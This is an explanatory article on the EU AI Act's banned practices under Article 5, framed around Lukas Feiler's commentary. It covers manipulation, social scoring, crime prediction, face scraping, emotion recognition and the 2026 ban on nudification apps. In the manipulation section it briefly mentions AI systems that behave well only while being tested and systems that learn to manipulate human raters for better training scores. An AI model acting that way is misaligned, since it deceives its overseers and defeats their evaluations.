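# Lukas Feiler's commentary on the AI practices prohibited by the EU AI Act

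## The commentary and the law it explains

The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. Most of it concerns AI systems that companies may sell and use if they meet certain duties. Article 5 lists the practices the Act bans, such as scoring people on their social behaviour or, with exceptions, live facial recognition by the police in public places. Each ban is a single long sentence with many conditions, and lawyers disagree about what many of them mean. Lawyers often interpret such texts with the help of a commentary, a book that prints a law article by article and explains each one.

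### The book and its authors

Feiler, Forgó and Nebel (2025) wrote *The EU AI Act: A Commentary*, which Globe Law and Business published in October 2025. Lukas Feiler is a partner at the law firm Baker McKenzie in Vienna. According to IAPP's *Lukas Feiler, CIPP/E*, a profile from an association of privacy professionals, he heads the firm's data, cyber and AI practice there and teaches AI law at the University of Vienna. Before moving into law, he developed software and ran computer systems for employers in Vienna, Leeds and New York, according to Baker McKenzie's profile, *Dr. Lukas Feiler*. His co-authors are Nikolaus Forgó, a law professor at the University of Vienna, and the lawyer Michaela Nebel.

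Feiler mostly litigates, often for technology companies. He represented Google before the EU's Court of Justice and, by Baker McKenzie's count, has acted in more than 25 prominent cases against the privacy campaigner Max Schrems and his organisation noyb. He has also defended two Austrian regional governments in mass data protection claims. This is useful background for readers of his commentary on banned AI practices, but his client list isn't evidence of how he interprets Article 5.

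The book opens with an introduction of nearly 40 pages, part of which treats the Act as product regulation. EU product law, such as the rules for machinery or toys, puts duties on whoever brings a product to market, relies on technical standards and conformity checks, and makes market surveillance authorities responsible for removing unlawful products. The AI Act adopts this approach, and its bans use the same terms. The book then presents the articles in order, each with comments. The publisher recommends it to businesses that want practical guidance, and to lawyers and judges.

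The publisher and booksellers show the contents list publicly, but none of the comments on Article 5. The comments start on page 127, and the next chapter starts on page 149. Reading them means buying the hardback, at £195, or the e-book. The contents list doesn't name an author for any chapter, so readers can't tell from it whether Feiler or one of his two colleagues wrote on Article 5. Readers without the book have to work out the bans from the Act itself, the European Commission's guidelines and scholars' published readings.

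Wolters Kluwer published an earlier and much larger commentary with nearly the same title as Feiler's, *The EU Artificial Intelligence (AI) Act*, in November 2024. Forgó, Pehlivan and Valcke edited it, and different authors covered different articles. Feiler and Beat König of Baker McKenzie wrote about the definitions in Article 3. Els Kindt and Catherine Jasserand wrote the chapter on Article 5, so the book's views on the bans are theirs, not Feiler's.

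### Terms that the bans rely on

The Act sorts AI systems by risk. The European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026) lists four levels: unacceptable risk, which Article 5 prohibits; high risk, which the Act allows under strict duties; transparency risk, where people must be told, for example, that they are talking to a machine; and minimal or no risk. High-risk systems include safety components of regulated products and systems for listed uses in eight areas, among them employment, education and law enforcement. A system that narrowly escapes a ban is often high-risk and therefore still regulated.

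The commentary refers throughout to two roles, provider and deployer. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority, except for personal, non-professional purposes. A firm that sells camera software under its brand is a provider, and the supermarket that installs it is a deployer. An employer that builds a tool for its own staff is both a provider and a deployer.

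Most of the bans cover three separate acts:

- **Placing on the market** is the first supply of a system on the EU market, for distribution or use, in the course of a commercial activity. It makes no difference whether anyone pays.
- **Putting into service** is the supply of a system for first use, either directly to a deployer or for the supplier's own use. A bank that builds a system in-house and never sells it still puts it into service.
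- **Use** has no definition in the Act. The Commission reads it broadly, as use at any point in the system's life after one of the other two acts.

Seven of the eight original bans cover all three acts. The ban on live facial recognition by the police covers only use, so selling such a system does not breach Article 5.

The AI Act defines biometric data as personal data obtained by technical processing of someone's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics, such as a face or a voice. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has a narrower definition, which also requires that the data allow or confirm the person's unique identification. Data about a face can therefore count as biometric under the Act even if it would not reveal whose face it is, which matters for software that infers people's moods or sorts them into groups.

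The Act, including Article 5, does not apply to some AI systems, mainly those used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes and those developed and used solely for scientific research.

Two kinds of non-binding text help to interpret the bans. The first is the recitals, the numbered paragraphs in the Act's preamble. Recital 28, for instance, explains that some practices are banned because they are particularly harmful and abusive and contradict EU values such as human dignity, equality and democracy. Courts use recitals to interpret unclear articles, but the Court of Justice has long held, for example in *Nilsson* (1998), that a recital cannot justify departing from an article's wording.

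The second is the Guidelines on prohibited AI practices, which the Act required the Commission to write. The Commission published them in February 2025, just after the bans began to apply. They are the fullest official explanation of Article 5, with examples for each ban. A company that follows them has a good argument if an authority investigates it, but no guarantee, because only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively and it may disagree with the Commission.

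### The eight original bans

Points (a) to (h) of Article 5(1) prohibit, in brief:

- (a) manipulating or deceiving people in ways that distort their behaviour and cause significant harm;
- (b) exploiting people's vulnerability due to age, disability or social or economic situation, with similar effects;
- (c) social scoring that leads to unjustified or unrelated bad treatment;
- (d) predicting that a person will commit a crime solely from profiling or personality traits;
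- (e) building facial recognition databases by untargeted scraping of images from the internet or CCTV;
- (f) inferring people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons;
- (g) sorting individuals by their biometric data to deduce traits such as race, religion or sexual orientation;
- (h) real-time remote biometric identification by law enforcement in publicly accessible spaces, outside a few listed situations.

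Profiling, in point (d), means automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as their behaviour or reliability. Remote biometric identification, in point (h), means identifying people at a distance, without their active involvement, by comparing their biometric data with a database. It is real-time if it happens without significant delay.

### Dates, enforcement and fines

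The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and the bans have applied since 2 February 2025. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives 2 August 2026 as the start of enforcement. Authorities were not yet enforcing the bans during the eighteen months in between, but in the Commission's view, people harmed by a prohibited practice could already rely on the bans before national courts.

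Breaches of Article 5 carry the highest fines in the Act, up to €35 million or, for a company, 7% of its worldwide annual turnover. The cap is the higher of the two amounts, as Jarovsky (2026) points out in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, but for small and medium-sized companies it is the lower. A provider that fails to mark AI-generated content as the Act requires risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover. Each member state decides whether and how much to fine its own public authorities, so a police force that breaks the rules on facial recognition may face a large fine in one country and none in another.

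### What has changed since the book appeared

A commentary published in October 2025 covers eight bans. There are now ten.

The Commission has to assess every year whether the list in Article 5 needs changing. It missed the first deadline, in August 2025 (Bertuzzi, 2026, *AI Act's bans, high-risk use cases first review expected in April*), and adopted its report on 20 May 2026. The Act contains no explicit test for adding a ban, so the Commission inferred one from the law's purpose. Under that test, a new or emerging practice justifies a ban only if it undermines EU values or fundamental rights and neither the current list nor other EU legislation addresses it. The Commission can change the list of high-risk uses itself, but changing Article 5 requires an amendment passed by Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments.

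The European Commission found it too early to act on almost everything. Most member states in the relevant working group saw no need for changes, mainly because nobody had experience with the bans yet. One member state suggested prohibiting AI systems intended to develop or distribute malware, but the Commission thought existing law already covered these adequately. A public consultation in summer 2025 drew 547 responses, and slightly more than 10% of them proposed new bans. The Commission counted everyone who skipped the question as satisfied with the existing list, so the result shows less support for the list than it seems to.

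The Commission also reviewed 3,791 incidents from January 2024 to May 2025 in a database that the OECD compiles largely from media coverage. Almost half fell outside the Act or under other EU laws. About 30% deserved a closer look, and roughly two thirds of those, or around 750 incidents, concerned Article 5. The summaries were often too short to classify a case with confidence, and many of the incidents happened outside Europe, so the figures roughly indicate where problems arise but don't measure how often anyone breaks the bans.

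The gap that stood out concerned AI systems that generate sexual deepfakes of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The Commission concluded that the bans on manipulation and on exploiting vulnerable people could not cover these systems, because those bans concern systems that influence how a person behaves. An app that undresses someone in a photograph harms them through the image, without influencing what they do. At the end of the report, the Commission notes a "potential regulatory gap" here. It leaves other practices for later reviews, including emotion recognition in migration, addictive design, AI companions and AI-assisted fraud, and postpones a fuller assessment until the bans have applied for at least a year and problems begin to show.

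By then the lawmakers had already agreed on new bans. Outrage over non-consensual nude images made with Elon Musk's chatbot Grok had put the subject on the agenda, according to Brussels Signal's *EU bans AI ‘nudifier’ apps and delays wider AI Act rules* (2026). The European Commission's *EU agrees to simplify AI rules to boost innovation* (2026) announced the political agreement between Parliament and the Council on 7 May 2026, thirteen days before the Commission adopted the findings of its report. The lawmakers put the bans into the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments that otherwise mostly delays and simplifies duties under the Act. The package has been in force since 27 July 2026.

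The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the amending Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which adds two points to Article 5(1). Point (ba) prohibits AI systems that generate or manipulate realistic images, video, audio or similar material of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person engaged in sexually explicit activities, without the person's explicit consent to that generation or manipulation. Point (bb) prohibits AI systems that generate or manipulate child sexual abuse material, as defined in an existing EU directive, except where national law provides a defence for people with a legal right to handle such material.

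Almost any capable image generator could produce such material if nothing stopped it, so the drafters had to decide which systems to prohibit. Their answer, in a new paragraph 1a, depends on the role. A provider breaks the ban in either of two cases:

1. Generating this material is the system's intended purpose, as with a "nudification" app.
2. The system's design or capabilities make such output reasonably foreseeable and reproducible without significant technical modification, and the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to prevent it reliably and to correct misuse that comes to light.

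A general-purpose image generator with good safeguards therefore stays legal even if a determined user occasionally gets past them. None of the eight original bans has a comparable provision about a provider's safety measures. The main dispute under the new points will probably be how good safeguards must be to count as "reasonable and adequate".

A deployer breaks the ban only by using a system for the purpose of making such material. Since people acting in a purely personal capacity are not deployers, someone who privately runs an acquaintance's photograph through a nudification app seems to fall outside this ban, though criminal law may still apply. The AI Act targets the supply of the app. Paragraph 1b further limits point (ba) by providing that an edit does not count as manipulation if it neither increases the exposure of intimate parts nor alters the nature of the sexual activity shown,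 such as adjusting the colours of an existing nude photograph.

Both bans have applied since 2 December 2026, with the same maximum fines as the other eight. National authorities and the AI Office, the European Commission's enforcement body for AI, both enforce them, and people can also go to court directly, according to the Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*. On the first day the Commission also used the Digital Services Act to ask Google Play, the Apple App Store, Google Search and Meta what they were doing to keep nudification apps from spreading through their services. The next day, nine of the ten most popular nudification websites were still accessible in the EU, NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reported. The Commission has published draft guidelines on the two new bans to supplement those of February 2025, and is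 taking comments until 8 January 2027.

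## Manipulation, exploitation of vulnerable people and social scoring

Points (a) and (b) of Article 5(1) concern AI that leads people into harmful decisions. Point (c) concerns AI that rates people, and how others then treat them. All three contain vague terms. According to the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025), authorities should interpret every ban narrowly, partly because the fines are high, but the Commission reads several individual terms quite broadly.

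### Banned manipulation

Point (a) applies only if all of these conditions are met:

1. Someone places an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system deploys a subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive technique.
3. The technique has the objective or the effect of materially distorting people's behaviour, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
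4. They therefore take a decision that they would not otherwise have taken.
5. That decision causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to them, to someone else or to a group.

The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, a series of articles on the bans, treats the causal link between technique, behaviour and harm as a separate condition. If an authority finds that a chatbot is manipulative and that a user lost their savings, it still has to show a plausible link between the two.

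A subliminal technique influences people without their noticing, typically through an image that flashes by too quickly to register or a voice masked by other sounds. *Vejledning om forbud mod AI der anvender skadelige manipulerende teknikker*, guidance from the Danish supervisory authority Digitaliseringsstyrelsen, limits the term to this traditional sense of stimuli that the eye or ear does not pick up. The Commission also includes misdirection, where a system draws attention to one thing so that people miss another.

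In its *Guidelines on the definition of an AI system* (2025), the Austrian Federal Chamber of Labour, which represents employees and consumers by law, proposed defining "subliminal" much more broadly to include all dark patterns. These are interface designs that push people into choices they didn't intend. The Commission instead counts dark patterns as manipulative or deceptive techniques, so the ban can still apply to them if they are likely to cause significant harm.

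Manipulative techniques typically exploit cognitive biases, psychological weaknesses or difficult situations. Recital 29 includes influence that people recognise but cannot resist. One of the Commission's examples is background sound that makes users so anxious that they change their behaviour and suffer serious harm.

Deceptive techniques present false or misleading information, as when a chatbot imitates a relative's voice to scam someone. A language model that merely gets facts wrong will usually not count as deceptive, especially if its provider has warned users, built in safeguards and kept it out of sensitive areas such as health. The Commission thinks the ban may cover a system that detects when it is being tested, suppresses unwanted behaviour during the test and resumes it afterwards, if significant harm is reasonably likely.

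### Intent and the word "purposefully"

The Commission's original proposal covered only systems intended to distort behaviour. Lawmakers added "or the effect" during the negotiations, as the Future of Privacy Forum recounts. An authority can now show either that someone aimed to distort behaviour or that the system does so even if nobody aimed to. If a well-being chatbot meant to help users live healthily pushes some of them into extreme exercise without rest or water, and a heart attack is a foreseeable result, the provider's good intentions are no defence. Having taken suitable precautions could help the provider.

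The word "purposefully" seems to make intent a requirement again. The Danish word is "bevidst", which means deliberate or conscious. The Chamber of Labour feared that consumer organisations would have to prove what a company was trying to achieve.

The European Commission answers that the purpose relates to the technique, not to the harm. A company that builds manipulation into its product can't escape the ban by showing that it meant no harm. The Commission also judges purpose objectively, by what a technique is designed to do or in fact aims at. On this view, a system can break the ban even if no human chose the technique, for example if it learned to manipulate from its training data or because manipulating human raters earned it better scores in training. "Merely incidental" manipulation is exempt if the provider has taken precautions against any reasonably likely significant harm.

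Tying the purpose to the technique fits the text well. Not requiring a human choice is more open to challenge, because "purposefully" and "effect" can both have meaning even if such a choice is required. A court could require that someone deliberately chose a manipulative technique, and still apply the ban if the technique distorted behaviour more than that person wanted. This part of point (a) would then not cover a chatbot that learned to manipulate on its own. The chatbot might still count as deceptive, since the Commission doesn't apply "purposefully" to deceptive techniques, although the grammar would allow it.

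### Impaired decisions and significant harm

To make an informed decision, people need to understand their options, the risks and benefits of each and, in the Commission's view, how the AI system may be affecting them. For the prohibition to apply, the system must substantially impair their ability to make such a decision. The Commission bases its test on the average-consumer standard in the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, the EU's general law against misleading and aggressive selling. Under point (a), authorities consider the average member of the group that the system targets. If the system tailors its messages so closely that an average is not informative, they may consider the particular individual.

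It is hard to prove that people would have decided differently without the technique. Following consumer law, the Commission accepts evidence that a technique is likely to change decisions, or capable of doing so, without requiring proof that it has. The Act supports this less clearly than the Commission suggests, because "reasonably likely" refers only to the harm. This hardly matters if distortion was the objective, but if an authority relies on the effect alone, a company could argue that the authority must point to decisions people actually took.

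The Act doesn't define "significant harm". The Commission counts physical, psychological, financial and economic harm, and considers how severe and lasting the harm is, whether it builds up over time, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are. Bruises and temporary discomfort are normally not enough. The Commission sets no minimum amount for financial losses, so lenders and retailers have no clear threshold.

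Whether harm is reasonably likely depends partly on what the provider or deployer could have foreseen and what they did to prevent it. They aren't responsible for causes outside their control, such as events in a user's private life.

The harm condition leaves much manipulation legal. A therapeutic chatbot may even use subliminal techniques to get people to stop smoking, because the benefit to their health outweighs temporary stress.

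### Exploiting vulnerable people

Point (b) applies to AI that exploits a vulnerability arising from a person's age, disability or specific social or economic situation, whatever technique it uses. The system must also have the objective or effect of materially distorting the person's behaviour in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. The Commission interprets exploiting a vulnerability as making use of it in a harmful way, which is also an objective test.

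The list of vulnerabilities is closed. Age includes children and older people. One of the Commission's examples is a toy that offers children digital rewards for increasingly risky challenges, such as climbing furniture or handling sharp objects. Disability means long-term physical, mental, intellectual or sensory impairment.

A specific social or economic situation is harder to define. Recital 29 mentions people in extreme poverty and ethnic or religious minorities. The Commission adds that temporary circumstances such as unemployment, migration status or over-indebtedness may count. Loneliness does not count, since anyone can experience it. A company that exploits lonely people may still violate point (a), but only if it uses one of the techniques listed there.

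The Chamber of Labour wanted this category to include the average, overburdened internet user. Its advisers regularly meet well-informed, well-educated people who have transferred their entire fortunes to online investment scammers. This is a fair reason not to assume that information protects consumers, but including the average user would leave the word "specific" with almost no meaning. The Commission requires a legal status or membership of a particular vulnerable group.

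The other main difference from point (a) is that point (b) does not require proof that the system appreciably impairs a person's ability to make an informed decision. The Commission explains that the vulnerability already reduces that ability. It also more readily treats harm as significant under point (b), since a risk that is acceptable for most adults may be unacceptable for a child. If both bans seem to apply, point (b) covers systems that target one of the listed groups, and point (a) covers manipulation that would work on anyone.

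An AI system doesn't automatically exploit a vulnerable group, such as poor people, if biased training data causes it to disadvantage them accidentally. It does exploit them if its provider or deployer knows that it discriminates unlawfully and that significant harm is likely, and fails to correct it.

The Commission also listed systems that generate child sexual abuse material among its examples of harm under point (b). It took the opposite view in its 2026 report, and the new point (bb) covers such systems directly.

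### A loan app under both bans

Suppose a lender offers a budgeting app to people who are already heavily in debt. Its AI model has access to their bank accounts and learns when each person is most likely to accept an expensive loan, perhaps late at night after a shop has declined their card. The app shows the offer at that moment, and users don't know why.

The hidden timing is the technique under point (a). The European Commission calls it manipulation when a system covertly reads consumers' emotions and offers them higher-priced products at the moment they are most likely to buy. The lender wants more people to accept, but that alone doesn't show that the timing appreciably impairs their judgement. The best evidence might come from the lender's own tests. If the same users mostly refuse the same loan at noon, the timing probably causes decisions they would not otherwise take. Significant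 harm is reasonably likely if many of them can't repay and fall deeper into debt.

Point (b) is easier to satisfy here. Over-indebtedness can be a specific economic situation, and the app makes use of it. The authority still has to show a material distortion of behaviour and likely significant harm, but not that the app hides anything. In a similar example from the Commission, an algorithm targets advertisements for predatory financial products at people in low-income postcodes who are in dire financial difficulty.

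Changing one fact at a time separates the two bans:

| Changed fact | Manipulation, point (a) | Exploitation, point (b) |
|---|---|---|
| The app sends offers at random times, but still selects people because of their debts | Outside, unless it uses another banned technique | Can still apply |
| The app explains the timing, and users can freely switch it off | Probably outside | Can still apply, though the distortion is harder to show |
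| The users have no debts and belong to no listed group | Can still apply | Outside |
| The loans are cheap and affordable, so significant harm is unlikely | Outside | Outside |

A bank may still use a customer's age or economic situation when it decides on a loan. The Commission does not regard this as exploitation if the bank follows financial, consumer, data protection and equality law, and designs the system to protect and support vulnerable customers.

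### Advertising and the Chamber of Labour's objection

Most AI that tries to influence people's purchases is ordinary advertising, which recital 29 protects to some extent. Under the recital, common and legitimate commercial practices that comply with the law should not "in themselves" count as harmful manipulation. The recital also includes a warning that manipulative AI can undermine people's free choice. In *Künstliche Intelligenz & Online Werbung*, Seyfried (2024) compares the two passages and asks when personalised advertising becomes harmful manipulation.

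The Chamber of Labour wanted a much stricter rule: if a company profits from a banned technique, authorities should presume that it acted deliberately and that the technique tends to harm consumers. The Chamber argued that intent and likely harm are hard to prove in individual cases, and that other EU laws require neither. The Audiovisual Media Services Directive, for example, forbids subliminal techniques in commercial communications. A company could therefore be better off manipulating people with AI than by conventional means. The Chamber thought this would mostly benefit large technology companies from outside Europe.

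The Commission largely met the Chamber's concern about intent without a presumption of intent, because a system's effect is enough even if nobody intended it. It did not meet the concern about harm, since manipulative systems that are not reasonably likely to cause significant harm fall outside both bans. Advertising that uses AI to personalise content to people's preferences is not inherently manipulative, and complying with data protection and consumer law makes a breach of the bans less likely.

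The Commission had little choice but to require harm, since the Act makes it a condition and guidelines cannot remove it. The Chamber is right that the AI Act sets a higher threshold than consumer law, but consumer law still applies. A shop that secretly times offers of overpriced shoes may fall outside Article 5 and still breach the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive.

Denmark's Digitaliseringsstyrelsen announced in September that it had completed its first inspections under the new bans, in sectors including telemarketing (*Første tilsyn med forbudt AI-praksis er afsluttet*, 2026).

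### Social scoring

Point (c) requires neither manipulation nor significant harm. It prohibits AI systems that evaluate or classify people over a certain period of time, based on their social behaviour or their known, inferred or predicted personal or personality characteristics, if the resulting score leads to either of two kinds of bad treatment:

- detrimental or unfavourable treatment in a social context unrelated to the one in which the data originated;
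- detrimental or unfavourable treatment that is unjustified, or disproportionate to the person's social behaviour or its gravity.

The score can be a number, a ranking or a label. The Commission takes "over a certain period of time" to mean that the data must span a period, which rules out a one-off rating based on a single, very specific situation. A system that calculates a score once, from two years of records, could therefore meet this requirement. Social behaviour includes almost anything people do, from volunteering to paying their debts, and personal characteristics include income, address and type of car. Because these terms are so broad, whether scoring is banned depends mainly on the conditions on treatment.

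Treatment can be unfavourable without causing damage, for example when an authority singles someone out for extra inspections because of their score. Rewards can count too, since they leave others worse off by comparison. The score need not be the only reason for the treatment, but it must play a sufficiently important part. It can come from another organisation.

A welfare agency treats people badly in an unrelated context if it flags them as likely fraudsters because of their behaviour on social media. Treatment is disproportionate if it is too severe for what people did, as in the Commission's example of a municipality that withdraws benefits from residents for returning library books late or putting rubbish out on the wrong day. Either kind of treatment is enough, and some systems involve both. In a Commission example that resembles the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, a tax authority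 profiles parents as suspected fraudsters using criteria such as low income and dual nationality, then stops their benefits and demands repayment, driving many families into severe hardship.

The 2021 proposal banned social scoring only by public authorities, but the final text also covers private firms. Being refused by an insurer, lender or landlord can hurt people as much as being refused a public service, and companies increasingly use scores. One of the Commission's examples of prohibited scoring is a life insurer that obtains unrelated spending data from a bank and uses AI to set higher premiums or refuse customers. By contrast, a car insurer may charge a driver more because a device in the car records speeding, if the increase is proportionate to the risk.

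### Two credit scores

A lender that scores applicants on their income, expenses and outstanding debts uses data relevant to whether they can repay. The Consumer Credit Directive requires this kind of information for creditworthiness assessments and forbids lenders to obtain information for them from social networks. If the lender follows such rules and treats applicants proportionately, point (c) does not apply.

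Suppose another lender scores the same applicants on what they post online, who their friends are and whether they volunteer. If it refuses someone a housing loan because of that score, it treats them unfavourably in a context unrelated to the source of the data, even if it calls the result a credit score. Using relevant data is not a complete defence, because a lender that denied someone all credit for years over one slightly late payment might still be acting disproportionately.

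The Chamber of Labour saw a loophole here, because a company could collect data for scoring from the start and then claim that it never left its original context. The Act's wording partly addresses this. It refers to the context in which data was "generated or collected", and people's posts originate in their social lives even if a lender gathers them specifically for a credit score. To keep permitted scoring to a minimum, the Chamber would also allow scores based on observable facts, such as the number of orders someone has placed, but not on presumed character, emotions or intelligence. The Commission did not adopt that limit, and point (c) mentions inferred and predicted characteristics without banning every use of them.

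If a market surveillance authority investigates a scoring system, the Commission expects the provider and deployer to show which data the system uses, that the data is lawful and comes from a related context, and that any bad treatment is proportionate. This comes closer to the presumption the Chamber wanted for manipulation, although Article 5 contains no such rule on the burden of proof and a company facing a fine could dispute it. Credit scoring that is not banned will be high-risk, according to another article in the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, so even the lender with the relevant data has further duties under the Act.

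## Crime prediction, face scraping, emotion recognition and biometric categorisation

Points (d) to (g) of Article 5(1) can apply to a system that manipulates nobody and causes no significant harm. Whether they apply depends on what the system does, which data it uses and, for emotion recognition, where people use it. According to *Prohibited AI Practices* (2025), the Commission's original proposal contained none of these four bans. Lawmakers added them during the negotiations.

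### Predicting crimes

Point (d) prohibits AI systems that assess or predict the risk of a person committing a criminal offence, based solely on profiling them or on assessing their personality traits and characteristics. The reason, given in recital 42, is that authorities should judge people on their actual behaviour. The recital's examples of characteristics include nationality, place of birth, number of children, level of debt and type of car. Profiling can also involve group profiles. If the police derive a profile of typical burglars from old cases and apply it to a particular person, they are profiling that person.

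The scope of the ban on crime prediction depends almost entirely on the word "solely". One of the European Commission's examples of a banned system predicts terrorism from people's age, nationality, address, type of car and marital status. If any additional input took such a system outside the ban, the police could avoid the ban by adding a trivial one. The Commission therefore requires other elements to be "real, substantial and meaningful". Those words aren't in the Act, but without some such requirement the ban would hardly ever apply. Objective, verifiable facts that the police established beforehand are the most likely to qualify. Nobody has settled how much such a fact must influence the result. One test would be to remove it and see whether people's scores change much.

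The exception covers AI that supports a human assessment of someone's involvement in a criminal activity, if that assessment already rests on objective and verifiable facts directly linked to the activity. Suppose the police suspect two people of planning an armed robbery because both have verifiably taken part in dark web chats about buying weapons. The police may then use an AI system that combines crime maps with number-plate data on the suspects' cars. The facts must be there before the AI is used, so an officer who merely approves a list of names generated by software can't rely on the exception.

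The Commission applies the exception generously to courts and prisons. A judge deciding on pre-trial detention may use a risk assessment tool trained on the criminal histories of people in similar cases and on factors such as age group, income and employment status. Several of these factors resemble those in the banned terrorism tool, but the judge is dealing with someone already accused of a specific serious offence and personally assesses the grounds for detention. The same model could therefore be legal in a courtroom but illegal if the police ran it on a whole neighbourhood. When the police use tools that the exception allows, those tools are high-risk, and the people overseeing them need the training and authority to stop using them.

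The ban clearly covers a police tool that rates children's risk of future violence by their links to siblings or friends with high scores. It doesn't cover software that predicts where burglaries are likely and helps the police plan patrols, because the software assesses places. But if the police add the score of a person's neighbourhood to that person's profile, the system is assessing a person. Predictions about companies are normally outside the ban, as are predictions of administrative offences such as petty traffic violations. Member states can't avoid the ban by relabelling a crime as an administrative offence, because "criminal offence" has its own meaning in EU law.

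Point (d) doesn't mention the police, so it can also bind private companies. The Commission applies it to firms that make such predictions on behalf of the police, and to firms that are legally required to assess customers for specific crimes, such as banks looking for money laundering. The ban doesn't cover banks that comply with anti-money-laundering law, including its limits on data and its requirement that humans verify the results.

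The Commission says the ban also doesn't cover companies that profile customers to protect their own business, if any link to crime is "purely accidental and secondary". A model that flags unusual refunds fits that description quite well, but a camera system that predicts which shoppers will steal fits it much less well, because its whole purpose is to predict crime. The Act has no exemption for protecting one's own property, so a court could apply the ban if such a system relied only on shoppers' characteristics.

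### Scraping faces

Point (e) prohibits AI systems that create or expand facial recognition databases by "untargeted scraping" of facial images from the internet or CCTV footage. Scraping means extracting data automatically, for instance with a web crawler.

The European Commission compares untargeted scraping to a vacuum cleaner because it takes in as many faces as possible without focusing on particular people or groups. A tool that searches for images of one wanted criminal, or of victims whom traffickers advertise on social media, is targeted and therefore allowed. A company can't avoid the ban by scraping one group after another until it has covered everyone, or by respecting robots.txt files, in which website owners tell crawlers which pages to leave alone.

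The ban on face scraping covers only images from the internet or from CCTV, such as cameras in airports, streets and parks. People don't agree to appear in a facial recognition database by posting a photograph of themselves online. The ban doesn't cover voice recordings or scraping without AI.

The purpose must be to create or expand a facial recognition database. In a typical prohibited case, a company scrapes photographs from social media, along with their web addresses and sometimes people's names, and turns each face into a string of numbers. Customers can then upload a photograph of a stranger and check whether the face matches one in the database.

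The Commission says the ban doesn't cover scraping just as many faces to train an image generator that produces pictures of fictitious people, because the generator doesn't lead to real people being recognised. It also excludes databases for training or testing other AI models if nobody uses them to identify the people shown. The Commission's reasoning isn't entirely consistent, however, because it also says that, for the ban to apply, it is enough that a database can be used for facial recognition, even if that isn't its only purpose. The ban could therefore cover a large training set that keeps names next to faces. Developers would be safer if they removed the names and didn't make the faces searchable.

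Reverse image search is a similar borderline case. The Commission treats it as targeted when a system receives a picture of a person and searches the internet for that face, and doubts that the matches form a database. This reasoning holds if the system starts searching only after it receives the picture. But a service that answers within seconds may rely on an index of faces it scraped earlier, and point (e) could prohibit building that index.

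The Commission considers untargeted scraping for facial recognition databases already illegal under data protection law, since no legal basis would justify it. Point (e) adds higher maximum fines and also covers companies that sell scraping tools but don't collect facial images themselves. Databases from before February 2025 don't breach the ban if their owners stop expanding them through untargeted scraping, but data protection law still applies to them.

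### Emotion recognition and the missing biometric data

Point (f) prohibits AI systems that infer people's emotions in the workplace or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. The reasons given in recital 44 include serious doubts about the science and the fact that workers and students have much less power than their employers and schools. In a Vienna master's thesis, *The regulation of emotion recognition systems in the EU*, Kolman (2025) notes that the recital lists the same weaknesses as a 2019 research review by Lisa Feldman Barrett and colleagues. They found that people don't reliably express an emotion through the same facial movements, that the same expression can accompany different emotions, and that researchers hadn't paid enough attention to context and culture.

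The main dispute is about which data the ban covers. Article 3(39) defines an emotion recognition system as an AI system that identifies or infers people's emotions or intentions "on the basis of their biometric data". Point (f) doesn't use this defined term. It refers only to AI systems "to infer emotions of a natural person" and doesn't mention biometric data.

In the 2024 Wolters Kluwer commentary, Kindt and Jasserand suggest that lawmakers may have intended the difference, so that workers and students would also be protected when a system infers emotions from sources other than biometric data, such as written text. The European Commission instead limits the ban to biometric data, to keep it consistent with the Act's other rules on emotion recognition. *Forbudt brug af AI*, a one-page guide from the Danish authority Digitaliseringsstyrelsen, has the same limit.

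Recital 44 supports the Commission's reading, because it describes the dangers of systems that infer emotions or intentions from biometric data. This support isn't conclusive, because the recital's wording on the ban itself refers to systems that detect people's emotional state, without mentioning biometric data again. Recitals also can't override an article's wording, so the Commission's reading depends on a court finding the words "infer emotions" unclear enough to interpret using the recital. The defined term nearby makes that finding plausible.

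Feiler's published comments don't settle the question. In a post for employers, Feiler and three Baker McKenzie colleagues write that AI systems designed to recognise employees' emotions are prohibited, but they don't discuss the type of data. His 2024 chapter on definitions, written with König, helps with the narrower question of what counts as a behavioural characteristic. Kolman reports that Feiler and König count observable features of behaviour, such as voice, gait, posture and keystroke rhythm.

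This matters for software that infers mood from typed messages. On the Commission's reading, an employer may use AI to detect from the words in staff chats that a team sounds frustrated, but the ban applies if the AI infers frustration from how people type, because it then uses biometric data. Employers who rely on this distinction take some risk, because the Court of Justice could still adopt Kindt and Jasserand's reading.

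There is also an argument for reading the ban more narrowly. An article in the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* points out that, under recital 14, the Act's concept of biometric data should be interpreted in the light of the GDPR's narrower one, which requires that the data could uniquely identify someone. Many emotion recognition systems don't use such data, so the ban wouldn't cover them. Kolman's account of the negotiations is a good answer to this. The original proposal copied the GDPR definition, and the Council then proposed removing the identification requirement, so applying it anyway would undo a deliberate change.

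### Emotions, intentions and physical states

Recital 18 lists happiness, sadness, anger, shame and several other emotions as examples. Physical states such as pain and fatigue are not emotions, and neither are visible expressions or gestures in themselves. A system may record that someone is smiling, but not conclude at work that they are happy. The European Commission's examples give these results:

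| AI system | Banned under point (f)? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Counts how often news presenters smile | No | It only records an expression |
| Infers from missing smiles that staff are unhappy | Yes | It infers an emotion |
| Detects that a professional driver is tired | No | Fatigue is a physical state |
| Detects anger in call centre staff's voices | Yes | It infers workers' emotions |
| Detects anger in callers' voices | No | The callers are customers |

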